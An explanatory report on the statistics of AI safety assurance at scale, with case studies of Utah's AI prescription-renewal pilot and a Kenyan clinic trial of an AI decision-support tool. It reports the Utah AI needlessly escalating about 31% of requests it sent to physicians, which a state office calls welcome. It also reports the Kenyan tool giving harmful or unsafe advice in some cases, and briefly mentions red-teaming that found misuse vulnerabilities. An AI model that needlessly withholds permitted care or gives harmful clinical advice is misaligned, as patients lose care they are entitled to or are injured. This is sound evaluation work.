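# Scaling AI systems from hundreds to millions of cases: error rates, rare failures and safety assurance

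## How errors add up as the number of cases grows

Developers usually test an AI system before release on a test set of a few hundred or a few thousand cases, such as X-rays, patient records or typed questions, whose right answers are already known. After release, the system may handle thousands of times as many. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions of queries the models process each day in use. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system's risk is acceptably low for a stated use, and it requires reasoning from the small number of cases to the large one. The arithmetic for this predates today's AI and needs little more than multiplication. Much of it comes from surgery, drug trials and diagnostic testing.

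### Error rate and error count

The error rate is the share of cases in a stated population in which a system makes a stated kind of error. The error count is the number of cases with that error. With an error rate p and n cases, the expected count is n × p. As use grows, the rate stays the same but the expected count rises in proportion to the number of cases, so a system that looked safe in a trial can look troubling in a national report.

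The chance of seeing at least one error takes one more step. A single case goes right with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another, all n go right with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one therefore goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Take a severe error that strikes 1 case in 10,000:

| Cases | Expected error count | Chance of at least one error |
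|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 300 | practically 100% |

Every row describes the same system. A team that tests it on 300 cases has a 97% chance of seeing no errors. A system that never made the error would also show none, so the test barely helps the team tell the two apart. At 30,000 cases, any count from zero to six would be unremarkable. At 3 million, the error is routine and its count is fairly predictable. Allowing for chance variation, the count would fall between about 265 and 335 in 95 of 100 such runs.

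Some cases are more hazardous than others. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own failure probability, and compute the chance of at least one failure as one minus the product of the queries' chances of success. The few most hazardous queries often account for much of the risk, and they use this regularity to forecast risk for sets of queries larger than the test. A test of a thousand queries will probably contain nothing as hazardous as the worst query in a million, even if the testers chose the thousand at random.

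If errors cluster because many cases depend on the same software, the expected number of errors is still n × p, but the chance of at least one error is no longer 1 − (1 − p)^n.

### What a clean test rules out

A rare failure is one so infrequent that a test of the usual size will probably contain none. After a test with no failures, it is therefore useful to know how high the failure rate could still be. The rule of three gives an estimate: if n independent cases show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this rule to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues restated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

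The derivation starts from the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the smaller that chance. One looks for the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. If the error rate were higher than this, n cases would all be free of errors less than one time in twenty.

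The approximation is good even for small samples. Eypasch and colleagues note that with 20 cases it gives 15%, compared with an exact 14%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and changing the 0.05 gives the bound for other confidence levels. The rule applies only when no failures occur. A single failure among n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

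Three hundred clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. A tester needs about 30,000 clean cases to lower that bound to 1 in 10,000. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds for the series ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They concluded that a small series "can say hardly anything about the safety of the technique".

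Researchers also use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* (2023), a study of an inhaled painkiller, aimed for 1,250 patients, which seemed feasible within two years. Its planners used the rule to calculate that finding no liver events in that many patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 liver events, however, so they added a comparison group. The number of cases needed depends on the rate one wants to exclude. Carter and Woolson describe a cancer drug that can leave up to 31% of patients with permanent hearing loss. If seven patients receive a protective treatment and none lose hearing, one can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%.

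Multiplying the 1% bound by 3 million cases gives 30,000 failures, a hundred times the true expected count in the example above. That is the worst case compatible with the test, so it is a mistake to treat it as a prediction. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations. They prefer that analysts state what they already know about the risk and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. For example, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to side effects not seen in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

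The rule also depends on three assumptions, each of which fails in ordinary circumstances. First, the cases must be independent. Ten notes about the same patient, or 300 scans from one machine, provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Second, the cases must come from the population in which the system will be used. Testers who collect only sharp images learn the failure rate for sharp images. Third, somebody must notice every failure, and a wrong dose that causes harm a month later goes unrecorded.

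People too readily assume that failures will be noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises readers who meet a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The hospitals' reporting systems had missed half of them, in many cases because staff did not regard the event as harm or did not normally record such events. The study covered hospital care in general, but medical AI is used in the same hospitals. If staff notice only a share d of failures in n cases, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × d). With d at one half,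 300 apparently clean cases exclude only rates above 2%.

### Prevalence and the meaning of a positive result

An overall error rate can hide what matters most in diagnosis because it combines missed diseases and false alarms, which have different consequences. If 6 people in 1,000 have a disease, a program that clears everybody has an error rate of only 0.6% but misses all six.

Four measures keep the mistakes apart. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. Prevalence is the share of the examined population that has the disease. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it is the figure a patient with a positive result wants to know. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give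 the formula that connects them:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of the population that the system flags correctly. The bottom line adds the false alarms. Consider a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 10,000 people:

| | Half have the disease | 6 in 1,000 have the disease |
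|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 5,000 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 4,500 | 54 |
| Healthy people flagged | 500 | 994 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | about 5% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the right-hand one, there are so many more healthy people than sick people that the tenth of healthy people wrongly flagged far outnumber the sick people correctly identified. Among a million people at the lower prevalence, the test would detect 5,400 of 6,000 cases, miss 600, and flag 99,400 healthy people for further examination.

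Monaghan and colleagues use the real example of a blood measure for prostate cancer, adjusted for the size of the gland. Among 2,162 men who had a biopsy, it flagged 489 of the 499 with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It cleared only 263 of the 1,663 without it, a specificity of 16%. Of the men it flagged, 26% had the cancer. If only 10 men in a group of the same size had such cancers, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about half of one per cent of the men flagged would have the cancer.

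Prevalence tends to fall as volume grows, and this changes the predictive value, although volume by itself does not. Developers often begin with patients whose doctors already suspect a disease. A system reaches very large numbers when health services offer it to people with no symptoms, few of whom are ill. A test accurate enough for a specialist's clinic may therefore be of little use in the general population, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains for makers of bedside tests.

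The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence falls. Textbooks usually assume this, as do Monaghan and colleagues, who note that features of a study or its population can make it untrue. The assumption may not hold for AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) notes that developers' datasets may contain more obvious disease than screening would find, and images taken under better conditions. Sensitivity measured on advanced cases will overstate how well a system finds early ones. If the datasets do differ in this way, predictive value after a wide rollout will be even lower than the formula suggests.

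### Distribution shift

A change in prevalence is one form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it handles in use. Medical papers often use the term "dataset shift". *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) uses it for a mismatch between the people whose data trained a program and the people the program should serve.

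*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a toy example to show how much the mix of cases alone can change measured accuracy. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions, but only if the tester knew those proportions and the cats and dogs tested resembled those seen in use.

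*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) followed a system from development into Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Some of the fall came from the lower share of abnormal X-rays at the hospital, which was 27.9%, compared with 48.4% in the training data. If the system's sensitivity equalled its specificity, and the developers' own test had the same mix as the training data, this difference alone would have lowered the score to about 0.74. Broken ribs and collarbones may explain part of the rest, since they accounted for many of the missed cases but made up only 0.46% of the training examples.

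A shift in context may go unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that machine-learning systems can be poor at recognising a relevant change and can go on making wrong predictions with confidence. The shift can come from a new hospital, new scanners, new imaging habits or a changing population. A software update can also alter performance, even when the patients stay the same. A test result therefore applies to one version of a system on one population, and becomes less reliable as either changes.

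### Two senses of consistency

People who ask whether an AI system is consistent may mean either of two properties, and a system can have one without the other.

A system is repeatable if it gives the same answer whenever it is given the same case. Older diagnostic programs usually were repeatable, but language models often are not, because they generate text by sampling from possible continuations. Jones and colleagues ran queries through models many times and found that many queries on which a model almost always behaved well still had a small chance, often below 1%, of producing harmful behaviour. A test that runs each query once will usually record such a query as a pass.

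Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how easily rerunning a case exposes their errors. Suppose one system has a random 1% chance of failing on each case, while another always fails on the same 1% of cases and never on the rest. Both have the same expected number of errors. Running a case again would usually expose an error by the first system, because the two answers would disagree, but would never expose one by the second, because it would repeat the same wrong answer.

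The other sense is equal performance across sites and groups. An average can conceal large gaps. If nine hospitals have an error rate of 0.5% and a tenth hospital of the same size has a rate of 5.5%, the overall rate is 1%. There is broad evidence of such gaps in radiology. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on data from outside the place where they were developed. Nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Part of that drop may reflect development results that were too favourable, but either way, a hospital that buys the program gets worse performance than those results suggested.

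Equal performance across groups is hard to establish when some groups are small. The rule of three applies to subgroups as well as to the whole, and drug-safety specialists use it for patients of a given age or sex. If a test of 300 cases, including 20 patients over 85, finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for patients as a whole but about 14% for the over-85s.

### Why volume hurts, and how it can help

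A constant error rate becomes a larger problem as use grows, first because it harms more people. Three hundred severe errors injure more people than three, and the larger number of cases handled correctly does not help the people injured. Judging whether the benefits outweigh the harm is a separate matter and requires more than the error rate.

Human review also tends to cover a smaller share of cases as their number grows. In a pilot, a clinician may check every answer. At five minutes each, checking 3 million answers would take 250,000 hours, or a full year's work for about 140 people. Few organisations that adopt AI to save labour will hire that many reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the cases they read. If they read every case, 30 of the 300 severe errors in 3 million cases reach a patient. If they read one case in ten, 273 do. About nine times as many severe errors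 reach patients even though the system's own error rate is the same, and this increase could not be seen in a pilot where every case was reviewed.

Automated checking can reduce the number of reliable checks needed, but it requires more test sessions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when a developer may stop testing. The method keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next case will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The paper tests it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, AI programs that write software over many steps. Testing stopped when the bound fell below 10%, a much looser target than 1 in 10,000. With a reliable check of every session, the method needed 3,045 checks on average. When a cheaper but fallible automated judge did most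 of the labelling, with reliable checks on a sample, the method needed only 896 reliable checks but 8,943 sessions, because it had to allow for failures that the judge missed. A language model supplied the failure labels for the dataset, so the figures only approximate what human reviewers would face.

In the same work, Li and colleagues show how volume can help. They prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of meeting a new kind of failure never rises as testers observe more cases, and eventually falls towards zero. The classic comparison is with a naturalist counting species, who becomes less likely to find a new one as the list grows. Known kinds of failure, however, still happen until somebody fixes them.

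Using a system at many sites also makes it possible to find patterns of error that no single site could see. A hospital that puts 300 cases a year through a system with a severe error in 1 of 10,000 will wait 33 years, on average, for its first. A thousand such hospitals will see about 30 a year, which is enough to find a pattern if they pool their reports. Some warnings can come before anyone is injured. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) used 186,266 retinal images from 44,135 patients to show that statistical tools can detect clinically relevant changes in the incoming images. This was a simulation on stored data, and the paper recommends a trial on shifts from a system's real history before any manufacturer relies on the method.

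All of this depends on people acting on the data. In the US hospitals that HHS OIG examined, staff investigated few of the harmful events they did record, and even fewer led to improvements in care.

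## Prescription renewals in Utah: what a few hundred reviewed cases can show

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, renews prescriptions, a decision normally reserved for licensed clinicians. The pilot is overseen by the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 and which can waive rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal role in renewal decisions. Under the plan, physicians would check every decision for the first few hundred cases, but not every decision after that.

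### What the system may and may not do

Doctronic's AI may renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, including hay fever tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners.

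A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system reads the drug and dose and checks them against records from Surescripts, a national network that holds data on dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent laboratory tests and any change in health. It recommends renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and otherwise escalates the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

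### Release after 250 reviewed cases

The contract sets out three phases. The last column applies the rule of three to the cases reviewed by the end of each phase, assuming physicians find no serious error in any of them.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
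| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | 0.24% |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

Early press reports described a stricter plan than the one in the contract. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026), physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI acted alone in that class. The contract sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. Its drug list has nine classes, so the reported plan would have required 2,250 reviewed renewals before the AI could act alone across the whole list.

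An error rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 errors in a million renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. An AI that makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals would still have a 78% chance of getting through the first 250 without one, and would make about 1,000 serious errors per million. A million renewals is a lot for one state, but Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and the company told Utah that its chatbot had already handled more than 14 million chats.

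Pooling all the drugs weakens the test further. Five of the 192 listed drugs are blood thinners or other anti-clotting drugs. If the first 250 patients took the listed drugs in equal numbers, only six or seven would be taking one of those five. Even seven cases without an error would leave an error rate of up to 35% possible for drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding. The version reported in the press is a much better design because 250 cases without an error in that class would lower the upper bound to 1.2%.

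Phase two gives stronger evidence, but the patient may already have the drug by the time a physician reads the case. The usefulness of phase three's sampling depends heavily on volume. Suppose Doctronic handles 500 renewals a month and a software change raises the serious error rate to 1%. A 5% sample would contain 25 renewals and have only a 22% chance of including any serious errors. At a million renewals a year, a 5% sample would contain 50,000 cases, enough to reveal such a change.

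The contract lists measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no level that the AI must reach. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) made phase two conditional on "consistent safety" in phase one. Reaching the 250th patient is not enough by itself to start phase two, though the state decides what counts as consistent.

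### The claim of 99.2% agreement

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. With so few disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate runs from roughly 0.2% to 2%, or 2,000 to 20,000 per million cases.

The study also counted plans as matching when the diagnoses differed. The AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases, so at least 18% of cases had matching plans but different leading diagnoses. That may be harmless in urgent care, where different minor illnesses often call for the same treatment, but it makes a matching plan weak evidence that the AI understood the case. The AI was not always wrong when the diagnoses differed, since experts who reviewed those cases judged its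 performance superior in 36.1% of them.

Even a perfect score in the urgent-care study would be weak evidence of how well the AI handles renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains why. Urgent care usually deals with a new complaint, and the clinician can question and observe the patient. In long-term illness, the clinician has to decide whether a drug still suits a patient whose kidney function, blood pressure or mood may have changed. That takes laboratory results and notes gathered over time, which neither a dispensing record nor a single conversation with an AI reliably supplies. The urgent-care study provides some evidence of the AI's general medical competence, but it doesn't estimate how often the AI would renew a drug that the patient ought to stop taking.

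### Five months of reviews

In May the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the sample were 250 requests, the main agreement figure of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%.

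The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, and in the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought renewal appropriate, or escalation overcautious | 655 | 87 |
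| Physician wanted more information, or thought escalation appropriate | 65 | 193 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or about 85%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because both approved most requests. Two reviewers who approved 72% and 74% of requests at random would agree on 61% of them.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the score, because the second physician read only the cases in which the first had doubts, and nobody reviewed the approved cases again. If a second physician had queried one in twenty of the approved cases, the share of recommendations with two approvals would have been about 86%.

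The Office wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. Tuning would turn some of the 87 needless escalations into renewals, but it could also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians wanted to see. The tuned system would also differ from the one the physicians had reviewed.

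### Agreement with a physician and being correct

A physician who agrees with the AI may be making the same mistake. In the pilot, reviewers judged whether each renewal was appropriate using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney diagnosis, or does not know that a hospital doctor has stopped the drug, the AI and the reviewer can both approve the renewal, and the case is recorded as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgment, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

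The state told the medical licensing board, in slides titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is moderately good news because it suggests that many of the disagreements reflect ordinary differences of opinion between doctors, and that the AI's judgement was not unusual by their standards. But rare dangerous errors could easily go unnoticed among those differences. Suppose physicians query 9% of each other's renewals, and an AI that is otherwise like them makes one additional serious error per 1,000 renewals. Physicians would then query 9.1% of the AI's renewals. The state would need about 1.3 million reviews of the AI's decisions, and as many of physicians' decisions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

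Doctronic rated the seriousness of each disagreement on a published scale, which is more informative than counting disagreements. About three months into the pilot, the Office reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". It also said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. The ratings cover only cases where the physician and the AI disagreed, so they would miss an error that both had made.

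Only patient outcomes can expose shared errors, which is why some researchers run trials that measure them. The pilot would have difficulty collecting this evidence. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company sends the data to Surescripts but does not alert a patient's own doctor to a renewal, relying on the patient to do so. A doctor who sees a harmed patient may therefore not know that an AI renewed the drug. The contract requires Doctronic to report only harm it becomes aware of.

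### The licensing board's objections

In a letter of 20 April, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to express concern and ask for strong safeguards.

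The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the agreement data. These safeguards address the worry about patients in phase one, but the board's argument is strongest for the later phases, when no physician would review a renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

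In May the Office gave a fuller defence in its memorandum, arguing that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board's description implies. It said that covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. Patients who stop taking their medicines also come to harm, and the Office cited an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. These are fair points, and the AI should be compared with human practice. But the Office conceded that national data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody has a reliable human error rate to compare with the AI's. It also accepted that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information that the AI lacks.

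The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records but not require it, partly because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum, the Office described kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposed that patients have current laboratory results on file for three anti-clotting drugs and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure tablet. It also proposed screening questions about bleeding, regular physician visits for riskier drugs, and the removal of flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Its later slides to the board recorded that one drug had been removed from the list. The board's concern about individual drugs led to changes that the agreement figures alone would not have prompted.

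Outside testers hired to attack the system found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Office judged these unlikely to harm typical users because of the pilot's safeguards.

### Liability and widening scope

Michelle Mello is a professor of health policy and law at Stanford and now a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she argues that the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal. Patients struggle to get renewals, and many long-term prescriptions change little. But she finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's errors injure patients. The state waived some of its enforcement powers but left patients' right to sue intact. However, as she points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, courts have rarely had to decide such claims.

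Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for the AI. But at the time of the May memorandum, its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

Mello also warns of scope creep, in which approval of a modest use of AI soon leads to much wider use. She considers most of the listed drugs low-risk, but the list may grow, because Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Utah has also approved other companies. Legion Health may renew some psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes a similar staged release, with a physician check on the first 250 requests. Nolla Health's AI may go beyond renewals and issue a first prescription for acne.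 According to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, physicians review only the first 100 patients in advance. Finding no errors in 100 cases would still leave an error rate of up to 3% possible. A looser bound is easier to defend for creams than for heart drugs, but physicians are reviewing fewer cases even though this AI has more authority.

### The pilot in October 2026

The pilot still appears to be in phase one. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of medical devices. In October, the Hungarian report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) said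 that a physician must still approve every renewal the AI recommends.

The state has started an independent evaluation, including outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. The agreement figures in Origo's account are still those published in May, which came from Doctronic's own physicians. The contract's first twelve months end in late October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. The wider programme continues to grow. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots, the newest being Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

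## Clinics in Kenya and US device reports: looking for rare harm

The Utah figures measure how often physicians agreed with an AI, not how patients fared. To learn whether an AI harms patients, researchers can run a trial that follows people treated with and without it, and regulators can collect incident reports once it is on sale. Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi, has hosted a trial of a language model that advises its clinicians. The United States depends heavily on incident reports to track its AI medical devices. Both methods can find harm that would not show up in a test of a few hundred cases, but they still miss a lot.

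### How AI Consult works

Penda's 16 clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship, rather than a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record and sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whenever the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

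*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that gaps in the patient's history set off so many red alerts in early testing that Penda relaxed the rule, though it kept red alerts for missing vital signs. With a stricter setting, the system catches more dangers, but officers also learn to dismiss its alerts.

The first evidence on safety came from an earlier version, which officers had to open themselves. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, the harm rate could still have been as high as 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians then reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them,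 or 7.8%. At that rate, an audit of 99 cases would have had about one chance in 3,000 of finding none, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. The two teams probably had different standards of harm or read different kinds of case.

### Fewer errors in the notes

In January 2025 Penda gave the new version to a randomly selected half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

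Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages, this implies that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%. Because these errors were so common, a few thousand rated visits were enough to show the difference.

However, the physicians rated clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes may improve the ratings more than the care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI helped pay for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

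### The randomised trial

In June 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues that mainly measured patients' outcomes. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group a patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14. A panel of six family physicians then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

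Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results can point in different directions if the AI group had more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

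| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic with sicker people. Penda's patients were similarly unevenly spread. Zimmerman, the largest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not publish failure rates by clinic, so the uneven spread is a likely but unproven explanation. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

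The adjusted figure is the better guide because the trial randomised officers, not patients. But it warrants some caution, since the adjustment turned a slightly worse result into a clearly better one. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics.

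Better notes did not clearly lead to better health. The panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded with AI higher, but the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received the correct antibiotics or in how officers treated high blood pressure. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

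### Clinicians as a check on the AI

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 11 of them (1.1%) unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 (3.1%) somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. These rates are low, but Penda sees many patients, and by the end of the 2025 study about 35% of visits in the AI group set off a red alert. If the whole network used the tool and the same proportions held, it would produce about four unsafe alerts a day and another 11 that were somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often AI Consult gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

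Clinicians are usually expected to catch such errors because they make the final decision. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged that 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Most of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned good advice. The panel rated 918 of the 1,000 alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Even if officers handled all the other 82 badly, at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice, and in at least 439 of those the officers must have ignored some or all of it. The panel may have been too harsh, since it read notes while the officer had the patient in the room. Even allowing for that, a safeguard that fails in seven cases out of ten is weak.

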